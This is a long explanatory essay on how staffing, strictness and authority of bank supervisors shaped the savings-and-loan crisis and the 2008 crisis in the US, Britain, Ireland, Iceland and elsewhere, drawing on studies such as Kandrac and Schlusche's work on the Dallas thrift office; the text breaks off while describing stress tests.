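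The Bank Board had too few people to supervise this growth, and it paid them badly. Its examiners earned $24,775 on average in 1984, according to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*. The OCC paid 24% more, the FDIC 31% more and the Federal Reserve 53% more. The associations regularly hired away the Bank Board's experienced examiners. The Bank Board also seemed timid partly because it was short of lawyers. Until 1984 it generally had only five enforcement lawyers, so it pursued only its strongest cases and compromised on the terms of its orders.

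The White House budget office limited the Bank Board's pay and staff, and Congress voted its budget, but these limits saved taxpayers no money because the industry paid for the agency. Edwin Gray, who chaired the Bank Board and wanted more examinations, told The Texas Observer (1989) that David Stockman, the head of the budget office, "didn't answer any of my letters". Gray had a reputation to defend, but his agency's actions support his story. In 1985 it moved its examiners to the payroll of the twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks, where the budget office's limits did not apply. This let the Bank Board add examiners, but it also made them employees of the industry they examined, because the associations owned the regional banks.

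The regulators of ordinary banks also lost examiners, partly because they thought they needed fewer. From the mid-1970s the OCC and the FDIC relied less on visits and more on computer analysis of the reports that banks filed, according to the FDIC's *Bank Examination and Enforcement*. Hiring freezes under Presidents Carter and Reagan cut the numbers further. The number of federal and state examiners fell by 14% between 1979 and 1984, and the average gap between examinations grew from 379 days in 1979 to 609 in 1986. The agencies had meant to concentrate on troubled banks, but even for banks with the worst rating the gap grew from 257 days to 313.

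The FDIC called the staff cuts "a public policy failure". It thought that more frequent examinations would have reduced the losses, but admitted that this was "impossible to demonstrate empirically". Its figures give that view some support. Excluding frauds, out-of-date ratings and a few other special cases, 28% of the banks that failed between 1980 and 1986 had held a good rating two years earlier. The share was 12% between 1987 and 1994, when there were more examiners and they visited more often. By then, examiners had also watched hundreds of banks fail, which must have taught them what to look for.

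More examiners would not have solved the whole problem at the savings and loans. Closing the insolvent ones in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but their deposit insurance fund held $6.3 billion, and proving that an institution is insolvent achieves little if the government can't afford to close it. The crisis eventually cost about $160 billion. Until 1987 examiners also lacked the authority to make a savings and loan set money aside for likely losses. The GAO's *Thrift Failures* found that examiners had recorded serious problems at failed thrifts over long periods, in some cases five years or more. Their successors at the OTS later did much the same at Washington Mutual.

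### The office that moved to Dallas

In September 1983 the regional bank that supervised thrifts in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) uses the move as a natural experiment. This is possible because the choice of Dallas seems to have had nothing to do with how risky the region's thrifts were. The official reason was Dallas's better airport. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, but Arkansas's members of Congress had kept it in Little Rock. Their influence weakened after the death in 1977 of Senator John McClellan, who chaired the Appropriations Committee.

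The supervisors had a few months' notice and a poor relocation offer. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 quit, including its chief, and nearly all who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. Two field supervisors, Bill Churchill and Charles Brooks, divided the five states and almost 500 thrifts between them. Later in the crisis, three thrifts was considered a normal load for one supervisor.

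The examiners, who worked for the Bank Board in Washington, left in smaller numbers. Even so, examinations per thrift fell by 28%, and many of the remaining ones lasted less than a day. In early 1986, the Bank Board's chairman borrowed 250 supervisors and examiners from the other eleven districts for six weeks of intensive examinations. Many thrifts had their first thorough examination in two or three years, and the staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department.

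Kandrac and Schlusche used the same method that Di Maggio and colleagues applied to the OCC's rules. They compared the change in risky lending at the district's roughly 170 federally chartered thrifts with the change at federally chartered thrifts elsewhere that followed the same rules.

They defined risky lending as commercial property loans, loans to developers, and investments in subsidiaries that could do business the thrift itself could not, all measured as a share of assets. Most of their estimates also adjust for local economic conditions and for each thrift's size, profits, capital and bad loans.

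| Measure | Dallas district compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Risky lending, average after the move | up 3.5 to 5 percentage points of assets |
| Risky lending, late 1985 | up more than 7 points |
| Total assets | up 15% to 21% |
| Reported capital | up 0.2 to 0.4 points of assets |
| Capital without accounting devices | down about 1 point |
| Cost of a failure to the insurance fund | up 30 to 48 points of assets |

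The extra 7 points of risky lending mattered because thrifts had so little capital, about 3.5% of assets on average by the mid-1980s. Losing half the money on those loans would have wiped it out. The two capital figures also show the risk of supervising from a distance. The thrifts' reports showed them getting safer because they were padding their capital with items such as goodwill and losses they had not yet recognised.

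Risky lending in the district stopped rising relative to the other districts once the borrowed examiners arrived in 1986. Any explanation other than supervision would have to account for both when the rise began and when it stopped.

The most plausible alternative explanation is oil, which dominated the economies of Texas and Louisiana. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, which also had little oil but belonged to another district. Arkansas's thrifts still took more risk after the move. Leaving out all the Texas thrifts barely changed the main result. The economists also matched the thrifts with similar commercial banks, which had other supervisors, and found no comparable jump in risky lending at the banks in those five states.

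This last check makes a regional property boom an unlikely explanation. But examinations of commercial banks in Texas also fell, from more than 1,200 in 1983 to about 600 in 1985 according to the FDIC, yet the matched banks did not shift heavily into risky loans. Perhaps banks react less to fewer examinations than to losing nearly every supervisor they know. Or perhaps sparse supervision is most dangerous at firms that have just been given new powers, as the thrifts had. In either case, the Dallas result is a poor guide to the effects of a 10% budget cut.

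The 170 thrifts were also all in one district and shared whatever else was peculiar to that part of the country, so the study is closer to one very well-documented case than to 170 separate ones.

Kandrac and Schlusche also estimated how many thrifts failed because of the move. Outside the district, 26% of thrifts failed, or odds of about 0.35 to 1. They calculated that the extra risk raised those odds by 30%, to about 0.46 to 1, or a failure rate of 31%. They therefore attributed 24 failures and $5.4 billion of losses to the missing supervisors. A five-point increase among 170 thrifts would mean only eight or nine more failures, so they must have applied the estimate to nearly all of the district's 500 thrifts, including state-chartered ones that weren't in the main comparison.

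Taken at face value, $5.4 billion is about 3% of the crisis's $160 billion cost. The true share was probably larger, because the figure omits the extra cost of failures that would have happened anyway. Still, it seems that the loss of supervisors made the disaster worse in one region and that the disaster had other causes. The journal version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), keeps the main conclusions about riskier lending and more frequent, costlier failures.

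### What smaller changes do

Regulators seldom lose three-quarters of a division in one summer, so anyone setting a budget would find it more useful to know what a modest change in supervisory attention does.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) used the Federal Reserve's twelve districts to study whether more supervision makes banks safer. Supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each district. A bank that ranks near the top by size in a district with few big banks might rank much lower in New York, so two similar banks can get very different amounts of attention because of where they are. The economists compared top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts.

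The journal version, *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, reports that the top-ranked banks had safer loans and steadier results, and suffered less when the industry turned down. They did not grow more slowly or earn less. Their shareholders got lower returns, roughly in line with the lower risk. That is a fair trade for shareholders and a good one for the deposit insurer, which bears part of the loss if a bank fails but gets none of the profit if it succeeds. But being the biggest bank in an area may change a bank's behaviour in other ways, and matching on size and business can't fully rule that out.

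The frequency of examinations also seems to matter. Marcelo Rezende and Jason Wu compared banks on either side of the thresholds that determine how often examiners must visit. Banks examined more often had fewer loan losses and overdue loans, according to Kandrac and Schlusche's first draft (2017).

In *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017), Gopalan, Kalda and Manela found that banks behaved worse after a regulator closed its field offices near them. They concluded that the benefits of local supervision outweighed the conflicts of interest that can arise when examiners and bankers become friends. In the journal version, *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), they report that banks that had lost their local office paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks at the same time and place, all of which raised their risk of failure.

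They think local examiners pick up information that a bank's accounts don't fully reflect. Correia and colleagues' records show that examiners also affect the accounts, because banks often correct their published figures just after an examination. In the year before it failed, a bank had a 30% chance of revising its capital downwards after an examination and a 2% chance of revising it upwards. Corrections like these can explain up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years. The computer models that the OCC was celebrating in 1983 therefore relied on figures that examiners' visits had helped correct, even though the models were supposed to replace those visits.

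In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) used the working hours of Federal Reserve supervisors to model how the Fed divides scarce time among banks. They found that more supervisory hours reduced a bank's risk, and that hours were especially scarce around the financial crisis. Eisenbach (2016) explained in a summary of the work that when trouble forces supervisors to cut hours somewhere, they cut them at small banks and not at large ones.

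After 2008 the Federal Reserve moved still more supervisory hours from small banks to the largest ones. The model implies that this made the small banks riskier and raised the average risk across banks. That average gives every bank equal weight, so the financial system as a whole may still have become safer.

Eisenbach and colleagues also found large economies of scale, so a bank twice as big doesn't need twice the supervisory hours. This weakens the case that regulators were badly short of staff before 2008. Staff per dollar of bank assets at the four main bank regulators fell by 43% between 2000 and 2007, while the average bank grew by about 74% after inflation. If, for illustration, doubling a bank's size added only 50% to the work, and every bank were of average size, staff would have fallen by about 28% relative to the work. That is still a serious decline, though a third smaller than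 the decline relative to assets.

### Stricter examiners under the same rules

More hours of supervision won't help much if the examiner is lenient. State-chartered banks in good condition often alternate between federal and state examiners, with an examination every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, uses this rotation to compare examiners, since the bank and the rules stay the same when the examiner changes. According to Correia and colleagues, federal examiners gave the same bank systematically worse ratings than state examiners did.

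According to Kandrac and Schlusche, banks put off fixing problems until the stricter examiners were due. Agarwal's team also found no relationship between the number of examiners an agency had and how lenient it was. This is compatible with the Dallas result because the two studies measure different things. Hiring more examiners increases the amount of supervision, but how strict each examiner is depends mainly on something else. If so, giving a lenient agency more money pays for more examinations without making them stricter.

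Correia, Luck and Verner applied the idea to the 2008 crisis. Early on, some banks happened to be due for a federal examination and others for a state one. Supervisors soon ran short of time and concentrated on banks they had already marked as troubled, so a strict early examination led to closer scrutiny for the rest of the crisis. The strictly supervised banks admitted more losses and paid smaller dividends.

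The strictly supervised banks were also more likely to fail, by 3.2 percentage points, when only 3.4% of all the banks in the sample failed. This is the opposite of what happened around Dallas because the supervisors acted at a different stage. Supervision before the bad loans are made can prevent a failure, but once the money is lost, a strict supervisor mostly makes the failure happen sooner. The strictly supervised banks that failed did so about a year earlier, and the insurance fund's losses on them were lower by about 9% of their assets, when the average loss was about 23%. Counting failures is therefore a poor way to judge supervisors in the middle of a crisis, because an agency can keep its count low by leaving insolvent banks open.

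Strict supervision had a drawback, since the banks under it lent less in every category during the crisis, including business loans, which had defaulted less than other loans. Correia and colleagues accept that some leniency can make sense in a crisis if it keeps banks lending.

Granja and Leuz found a better outcome in *The Death of a Regulator*, which studies thrifts that moved to stricter supervisors after the Dodd-Frank Act abolished the OTS. The new supervisors made thrifts correct weaknesses in their management and lending practices, and the thrifts then lent more. The two findings on credit are compatible because the timing differed. A bank that has to admit losses in the middle of a panic has little choice but to shrink. The OTS closed in 2011, when a badly run thrift had time to improve.

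Correia and colleagues also compare failed banks with survivors, which the reviews of failed banks in 2008 did not do. More than 80% of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 had faced a public enforcement action by a federal agency, but so had 35% of the banks that didn't fail. With around 550 failures among 10,000 banks, that is roughly 440 failed banks and 3,300 survivors, so close to nine in ten of the banks that faced such an action did not fail. Some of them were never in danger, and the figures don't show how many the regulators saved. But federal bank regulators took public action far more often than a reader of those reviews would guess.

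### Evidence on securities regulators

This kind of test is harder to run on an agency such as the SEC, because a country usually has only one securities regulator, with no rotation or neighbouring district to compare it with. Howell Jackson and Mark Roe's *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws* (2009) compared countries instead, and found that those with better-resourced securities regulators tended to have more developed financial markets.

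This study has the same weakness as counting visits to failing banks. Good enforcement may attract investors, but a large stock market also generates the fees and political interest that support a large regulator. Market size is also a poor measure of how safe firms are. The study supports the general view that securities regulators need resources, but it can't show whether a bigger SEC would have restrained Bear Stearns.

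### From thrifts and small banks to 2008

The Dallas experiment gives a very rough idea of how much the staffing decline before 2008 could have mattered. Losing 77% of a supervision division raised a thrift's chance of failure by about 5 percentage points. If the effect were proportional, the 15% fall in the bank regulators' staff between 2000 and 2007 would have raised a bank's chance of failure by about 1 point, and the 43% fall relative to bank assets by nearly 3. But the effect may not be proportional. Losing a few examiners could matter less than this if they did the least useful work, or more if they were the only ones who understood derivatives.

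An increase of 1 to 3 percentage points would be large for most banks, since only 3.4% of the state-chartered banks in Correia and colleagues' sample failed during the entire crisis. But those banks all had less than $10 billion in assets, a small fraction of Washington Mutual's. Larger banks have examiners on site all year or nearly so, and what matters there is whether the examiners understand the business and can win an argument with its managers. Silicon Valley Bank still had a "satisfactory" rating not long before it failed in 2023.

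The method also limits what these studies can show about a system-wide crisis. Each compares some banks with others at the same time, so it can't detect the effect of anything that influenced all of them equally. If every supervisor in the country had believed that highly rated mortgage securities were safe, a comparison between strict and lenient supervisors would have found no difference in how many of them banks held, and a reader might have concluded that supervision didn't matter. The studies also treat each bank as a separate case. In a panic, one bank's failure frightens the lenders of the next, so preventing it may do far more good than the studies measure at that bank. Strict supervision can also push risky loans to a competitor, in which case the studies overstate the benefit.

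Examiners are also better at recognising a bank in trouble than at predicting which healthy banks will get into trouble. Correia and colleagues found that a model using only the confidential ratings could identify about 75% of the banks that would fail within a year, while wrongly flagging less than 1% of the rest. By then, however, the banks had already made the bad loans. Over longer periods, the ratings predicted failure less well than simple measures of financial performance, which anyone can calculate from a bank's published accounts.

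## How other countries' regulators fared

Comparing countries can reveal mistakes that every American supervisor made. Banks in rich countries borrowed in the same markets and followed broadly similar capital rules, but their supervisors differed in number, powers and attitudes. Inquiries in Britain, Ireland and Iceland all found that too few people were watching the biggest banks. In Britain, and largely in Ireland, the regulator had few people because it had decided not to examine banks closely.

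### Britain's choice to have few supervisors

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated British banks, insurers and markets until 2013. Its own board approved its budget, and levies on the firms it regulated paid for it, so keeping the FSA small did not save taxpayers money.

The first big failure of the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that suffered a run in September 2007. The FSA's internal review found that supervisors had not followed up weaknesses in the bank's business model, their managers had not checked their work, and too few people were assigned to the bank. Key meetings also went unrecorded, according to *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*. But the FSA's board said that acceptable supervision might not have changed the outcome, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance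 supervision* (2008).

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) was a far bigger problem. The government put £45.5 billion into it to prevent its collapse. According to the FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), seven people supervised the bank in early 2005. By October 2007, when RBS was completing its takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, there were four and a half, counting a manager who also looked after Barclays as half. RBS had 226,400 employees at the end of that year, or about 50,000 for each supervisor. One person covered the investment banking of both RBS and Barclays, and when that person left in September 2007, the FSA took seven months to find a replacement.

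The team shrank partly because the FSA adopted a strategy of "fewer, better staff" in 2006, and later because it moved people to deal with the wider crisis. The FSA also introduced a "regulatory dividend", lighter supervision for firms that cooperated and seemed well run. RBS received one in both 2006 and 2007.

The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, even advertised its thin staffing. When the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained in May 2005 that heavy-handed supervision was holding back business, McCarthy wrote back that the FSA had only six people supervising HSBC, and that American regulators used far more for banks of similar size. Gordon Brown, who ran the Treasury, was meanwhile promising "not just a light touch but a limited touch".

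It is hard to blame a shortage of money for the failures in the FSA's supervision of RBS. The FSA's reviewers found no sign that anyone had turned down the RBS team's requests for specialists. More supervisors would also have been cheap. The team had grown to 23 people by 2011, 18.5 more than in October 2007. If each cost £200,000 a year, a generous guess, the extra staff would have cost £3.7 million a year. By December 2011 the government's stake in RBS had lost about £25.5 billion. The extra supervisors would have paid for themselves if they had reduced the yearly chance of such a loss by about one in 7,000.

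However, they would also have needed permission to challenge the bank. The team had noticed in 2005 that RBS was lending heavily on commercial property. The FSA decided not to limit those loans or demand more capital, and instead asked the bank to test how it would cope with a recession. RBS appeared to make little progress on the tests, but the FSA didn't return to the tougher options. When supervisors drafted a letter to the RBS board that year, they showed it to the bank's chief executive first and accepted two of his changes that may have softened its criticism.

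RBS did not need the FSA's approval to buy ABN AMRO, which was one important gap in the regulator's authority. The international capital rules were also very weak. Under the stricter definition of capital that regulators adopted after the crisis, RBS's ratio at the end of 2007 would have been about 2%, while the new standard requires at least 9.5%. More staff enforcing the old minimum would not have brought RBS up to the new standard, although the FSA could ask an individual bank to hold more than the minimum.

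Northern Rock and RBS failed under different kinds of bad supervision. Northern Rock's supervisors did not follow the FSA's procedures, and held only eight of their scheduled meetings with the bank in 31 months. The RBS team held 119 meetings in under four years and, with one exception, did what the FSA expected of it. At RBS the problem was the procedures, and a more diligent team of the same size would probably have made little difference.

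HBOS, a merger of the Halifax and the Bank of Scotland, needed emergency loans from the Bank of England in October 2008. Its supervisors had already identified its risky property loans, its dependence on borrowing from financial markets and its weak controls overseas, according to *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), a joint report by the FCA and PRA, which replaced the FSA. But the supervisory team changed managers three times, and in late 2005 the FSA shortened the list of problems it was formally tracking at HBOS to save supervisors' time.

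The FCA and PRA thought more sceptical supervision could have led to a different outcome, but only with many more people, more experience, a different approach and support from the top. The British failure combined unwillingness with a lack of resources. The FSA didn't want to challenge banks, so it hired too few people to do so, and the few it had were in no position to try.

The Bank of England's *HBOS Report Press Conference* (2015) put more weight on authority, saying that the light-touch approach and poor international standards had left supervisors without the tools they needed. All these verdicts come from the FSA or its successors, which had an interest in presenting the old approach as one they had abandoned. The staffing figures and McCarthy's letter are harder to discount for that reason.

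### Three people for two Irish banks

Irish banks borrowed heavily abroad and lent the money for houses, land and building projects at home. They had not bought American mortgage securities, so a regulator needed no special knowledge of derivatives to understand the danger. In September 2008 the government guaranteed €365 billion of the banks' debts, almost two and a half times the country's yearly national income.

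*The Irish Banking Crisis* (Honohan, Donovan and colleagues, 2010) is the most useful account of the Irish regulator's failure. Patrick Honohan was governor of the central bank, which shared responsibility with a semi-separate body called the Financial Regulator. The department that supervised banks grew from 44.5 staff in 2003 to 48 in 2008, while the assets of the institutions it oversaw grew from €575 billion to €1,412 billion, or from about €13 billion to €29 billion per member of staff. The department often struggled to hire because banks paid better, and 15% of its posts were vacant in 2008.

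In 2005 three people supervised both Bank of Ireland and Anglo Irish Bank, whose combined loans peaked at about €200 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Report highlights how inadequately financial regulation is resourced*. Two others covered Allied Irish Banks and Irish Life and Permanent, and another four carried out inspections across the industry. Five people, 11% of the department, worked on new international capital rules and other European business.

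The supervisors mostly checked whether banks had good committees and risk-management systems. They did not examine in detail what property developers had pledged as security, or how much of their own money the developers had put in. As a result, they never believed that any bank was in serious difficulty, whereas Washington Mutual's examiners had found the problems there.

But Irish supervisors were also reluctant to act on what they did find. Before 2008 they had never penalised a bank for breaking a rule meant to keep it safe. They wrote to one institution about serious weaknesses for years without getting them fixed. Banks could get a junior supervisor's demand set aside by complaining to senior officials. Lobbying also helped to stop a proposed code on how banks should be run and a proposed requirement for directors to certify that their firms were obeying the rules.

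Honohan and colleagues named an "under-resourced approach" to supervision as one of three root causes, alongside excessive deference to banks and an unwillingness to confront the danger. Elsewhere they listed the number and skills of the staff among factors that were "not fundamental". These statements are compatible if the first mainly faults the approach, since supervisors who trust a bank's managers need few staff. Honohan's team doubted that hiring more people would have helped much if supervisors had kept relying on persuasion, but also thought that so few people could not supervise banks effectively.

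The Irish parliamentary inquiry's report, *Tuarascáil ón gComhchoiste Fiosrúcháin* (Oireachtas, 2016), later described the regulator as "light touch" and non-intrusive, though the regulator's managers had never accepted the term "light touch". A lack of legal authority was a smaller part of the problem. A banking supervisor told the inquiry that the standards the department relied on had no legal force (Oireachtas, 2015), but the regulator had other powers that it did not test. Honohan thought that a cap on property lending, or much higher capital requirements for risky loans several years earlier, would have made a big difference.

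### Iceland's banks outgrow the state

Iceland is the strongest case for plain underfunding. The assets of its three big banks grew from a little more than the country's yearly output at the turn of the century to nine times yearly output at the end of 2007, according to the official inquiry, the Special Investigation Commission's *Causes of the Collapse of the Icelandic Banks* (2010). All three banks collapsed in October 2008.

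Iceland's Financial Supervisory Authority (FME) had about 45 employees in 2007. Kaarlo Jännäri, a retired head of Finland's regulator, reviewed it at the request of Iceland's government and found that about half its staff worked on banks (*Report on Banking Regulation and Supervision in Iceland*, 2009). If that share was the same in 2007, and those staff had worked only on the big banks, each big bank would have had seven or eight supervisors. That is slightly more than RBS had, but Iceland's supervisors were leaving much faster. More than a quarter of the FME's staff left in 2006, many of the best for private-sector jobs.

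Levies funded the FME, but any increase required a change in the law, and the industry had a formal say through a consultative committee. Jännäri found that banks and other firms had used the committee and other lobbying to hold down the FME's budget until 2007. Unlike the FSA, the FME had been asking for more money and not getting it.

The Special Investigation Commission thought that the FME, besides lacking money, had failed to use some of its powers. It could have made the banks hold more capital as they moved into riskier business, the commission found. One commission member said the agency took no action "despite seeing laws broken", according to the Red Deer Advocate's *Icelandic ’s former PM, central bank chief faulted in bank meltdown*. The central bank had also weakened the effect of its limits on foreign-currency risk when it could have kept them strict.

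A bigger budget might not have been enough, because Iceland had about 300,000 people and its banks were recruiting from the same small pool of financial specialists as the FME. A supervisor in that position can also reduce its workload by stopping banks from growing beyond what it can understand. That takes a few senior people willing to say no, but far fewer examiners than supervising the larger banks would.

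| Country | People watching the largest banks | What they missed or left alone | What the inquiries blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4.5 to 7.5 for RBS before its failure; 6 for HSBC | Weak capital, unstable funding, property loans, the ABN AMRO takeover | A light-touch policy that produced low staffing, and weak global rules |
| Ireland | 3 for Bank of Ireland and Anglo together | Loans to developers, poorly run banks | Deference first, with low staffing as part of it |
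| Iceland | Roughly 20 to 25 for all banks | Growth to nine times national output | Too few staff, and failure to enforce the law |

### Canada, Australia and Spain

No Canadian bank failed in 2008 or needed the government to buy its shares. The federal regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, generally limited a bank's assets to 20 times its capital and expected banks to hold more capital than the international minimum. Canada's banks had bought most of the big securities dealers after a 1987 change in the law, so the same regulator oversaw both. The parent companies of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had no such limit on their assets.

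This is good evidence that a simple rule and a single responsible agency can help. But Canadian banks still had some trouble under this regulator. CIBC, one of the largest, lost about C$2 billion in its 2008 financial year, mostly because of American mortgage investments. In August 2007, the market froze for about C$32 billion of short-term debt issued by firms other than banks. The government later bought insured mortgages from the banks to give them cash.

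*Why Are Canadian Banks More Resilient?* (2009), an IMF paper by the economists Lev Ratnovski and Rocco Huang, compared the 72 largest commercial banks in rich countries. They found that Canadian banks stood out mainly for relying on ordinary deposits, which are less likely to be withdrawn suddenly than loans from other financial firms. They also partly credited regulation. But the deposits came partly from the banks' large branch networks, so the advantage was not all due to supervisors.

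Australia strengthened its regulator after HIH, one of the country's largest insurers, collapsed in March 2001 with losses of up to A$5.3 billion. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) was less than three years old at the time. A royal commission concluded that APRA had not caused the collapse but had missed warnings and reacted too slowly. The government replaced APRA's part-time board with full-time executives and gave the agency more resources. APRA became more intrusive, and in 2003 it tested whether lenders could survive a 30% fall in house prices. None of Australia's four largest banks failed in 2008.

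APRA gained both money and the will to act, so its recovery fits the view that the two work best together, but it can't show which mattered more. None of the four banks had failed before APRA's reform, so their survival afterwards is weak evidence that the reform saved them. They had borrowed heavily abroad, and in October 2008 the government guaranteed their deposits and new borrowing.

HBOS offers a rare comparison because it did similar business under different regulators. According to the FCA and PRA, it took the risky features of its British corporate lending to Ireland and Australia, and both businesses grew very fast. By September 2008, customers of both were withdrawing money. Australia's stronger regulator, APRA, therefore did not stop HBOS from building a vulnerable business there. This may be partly because the FSA relied on APRA without being clear about how much of the Australian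 business APRA oversaw.

Spain's experience is a reason not to judge a regulator by its reputation. From 2000 the Bank of Spain made banks set money aside in good years for losses that had not yet appeared, a system called dynamic provisioning. Iceland's Special Investigation Commission suggested this system as one way Iceland could have restrained its own banks. The Bank of Spain also discouraged banks from hiding risky securities in separate companies. Spain's two biggest banks, Santander and BBVA, came through 2008 well.

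Spain's savings banks, the *cajas*, fared badly. They had lent heavily to property developers, and regional politicians had great influence over many of them. The banks' reserves softened the losses but were much too small to cover them, and in 2012 Spain needed about €41 billion of European money to repair its banks. Again, some examiners had recognized the danger. In May 2006 the association of Bank of Spain inspectors complained in a letter to the economy minister that the central bank's governor was too passive about the growing risks.

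The *cajas* and the large commercial banks had the same national supervisor and the same provisioning rules, so neither the supervisor nor the rules explain why the two groups fared so differently. Ownership is a more likely reason. The *cajas* had no ordinary shareholders, which made it hard for them to raise capital, and a supervisor who challenged a *caja* could also be challenging a regional government.

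### Was it supervision or something else?

Canada and Australia had other advantages, but countries that fared badly shared most of them. A handful of banks dominated both markets, which may have reduced the pressure to take risks to keep up with competitors. But three banks also dominated Iceland, and large banks dominated Britain and Ireland. Concentration may help if the banks are content with their position, but other Irish banks lowered their standards to protect their market share from Anglo Irish Bank and British lenders.

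Mortgage law has a similar problem as an explanation. In most of Canada and in Australia, a borrower who gives up a house still owes any debt that its sale doesn't cover, which discourages people from walking away, but the same is true in Britain, Ireland and Spain. Canada's requirement that borrowers with small down payments buy mortgage insurance is a better explanation, since it made lenders meet the insurer's standards. But such a rule would not have protected Irish banks much from losses on their loans to developers.

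Chinese demand for iron ore and coal supported Australian incomes through 2009, which helped borrowers keep paying. This is probably the best alternative explanation for Australia. It works less well for Canada, whose exports fell sharply in the recession while its banks remained sound. House prices in both countries never fell as far as they did in Ireland or Spain. Good supervision may have kept the housing booms smaller, or the banks may never have faced the same test.

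Differences in spending explain even less. Honohan and colleagues cite the FSA's comparison of what regulation cost in 2005 relative to the assets regulators oversaw.

| Country or territory | Cost of regulation per €1 million of assets | Large banks in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | €7 | Several rescues |
| United Kingdom | €10 | Several rescues |
| France | €13 | State support |
| Ireland | €14 | Near-total collapse |
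| Hong Kong | €26 | No large rescue |
| Singapore | €28 | No large rescue |
| United States | €177 | Many failures and rescues |

The table gives some support to the idea that better-funded regulators do better only if it leaves out the United States, whose regulators spent almost 18 times as much as British ones for each euro of assets. The comparison is rough because the United States had thousands of small banks and many overlapping agencies, whereas London and Dublin hosted large amounts of international business that may have been cheap to oversee. Ireland's regulator also looked better funded than Britain's, though few of its staff worked on banks. National totals are therefore little help in judging whether anyone was watching Anglo or RBS.

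### What the cross-country statistics found

Statistical studies try to deal with these alternatives by comparing many countries at once. Ouarda Merrouche and Erlend Nier of the IMF studied rich countries from 1999 to 2007 in *What Caused the Global Financial Crisis?* (2010). They compared three possible causes of dangerous financial growth, such as bank lending that outran deposits: money flowing in from abroad, low central bank interest rates, and weak supervision and regulation. In simplified form, they tested whether

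*growth in risk = a × foreign money + b × (foreign money × weakness of supervision)*

They found that foreign money mattered, and that it mattered more where supervision and regulation were weak, so both *a* and *b* were positive. Differences in interest-rate policy did not explain the differences between countries. This partly answers the joint dissenters on the American crisis commission. Cheap capital did flow in, but its effect seems to have depended on how strong supervision was.

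*Bank Regulation and Supervision around the World* (2012), by Martin Čihák and three colleagues at the World Bank, draws on a survey of regulators in 143 countries and territories. Countries that had a crisis defined capital more loosely, set fewer limits on what banks could do besides banking, and treated bad loans less strictly. Private investors there also had weaker reasons to monitor banks. Most of these are differences in the rules, and they support the complaint that regulators were enforcing the wrong minimum.

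James Barth, Gerard Caprio and Ross Levine started the surveys on which such research relies. In *Rethinking Bank Regulation* (2006), which covered more than 150 countries, they found little evidence that giving supervisors more power made banks safer or more efficient. They thought powerful supervisors often served politicians or banks instead of the public, which fits their later criticism of American agencies. Making banks disclose more, so that investors could discipline them, seemed to work better. But investors did no better than supervisors at spotting the danger at RBS or Anglo.

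All three results are weaker than the number of countries suggests. The surveys mainly record which powers regulators have, and contain much less information about whether officials use them. A regulator can have every power on the questionnaire and never penalise a bank. Ireland's regulator, for example, penalised none before 2008. If formal powers are a poor guide to behaviour, a study could find that they have no effect even though determined supervision has one.

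There are also too few rich countries with large banks to test many explanations together. With 25 countries, a correlation has to be at least about 0.4 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so moderate effects are easy to miss. And if a researcher tests ten independent factors that have no real effect, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one will look significant.

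The countries weren't independent cases. British banks competed in Ireland, Icelandic banks took deposits in Britain, and the failure of Lehman Brothers hit all the countries in the same week. HBOS used the same lending strategy in three of the countries compared here.

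## What happened when regulators got more money after 2008

After the crisis, American financial regulators got stronger laws and, for several years, more staff. If a lack of money had been their main problem, they should have done better afterwards. Three large banks failed within two months in 2023, but those failures are an imperfect test of this, because the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff had stopped growing seven years earlier.

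### What the reforms added

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 closed several of the gaps in authority that the crisis had exposed. It put most privately traded derivatives under the CFTC and the SEC, and it required the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for banks with more than $50 billion of assets. It also abolished the OTS and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to police mortgages and other consumer lending. The bureau's funding has been contested in Congress and the courts ever since.

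Congress more than doubled the CFTC's funding, from about $112 million for 2008 to $250 million for 2015. But by then the agency was also responsible for a swaps market many times larger than the futures markets it had struggled to oversee. The SEC's appropriation rose from $906 million to $1.5 billion over the same years.

The bank regulators, which set their own budgets, grew too. The number of OCC examiners rose by about 27% between 1999 and 2024, according to Daniel Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (July 2026). The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by half, from 2,448 in 2001 to about 3,700 in 2022. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who led the Fed's work on bank regulation after the crisis, doesn't think this was enough. The combined assets of the five largest banking groups more than tripled after inflation between 1999 and 2024, to $13.2 trillion.

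His comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Chase Manhattan and J.P. Morgan were separate banks in 1999 and are one bank now, so mergers alone moved a lot of existing assets into the top five. But Federal Reserve figures show staff falling behind the growth in bank assets over a shorter period. The Fed's supervisory staff grew steadily from 2009 to 2016. Over the next six years, the Fed chose to let the number fall by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. Consumer prices rose by about 22% in that time, so staff fell by roughly 14% relative to inflation-adjusted assets.

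### How a stress test works

The best-known use of the new resources is the annual stress test of large banks. Examiners before 2008 mostly looked at how much capital a bank had. A stress test estimates how much it would have left after a disaster:

1. The Federal Reserve invents a severe recession, with paths for unemployment, house prices, share prices and interest rates.
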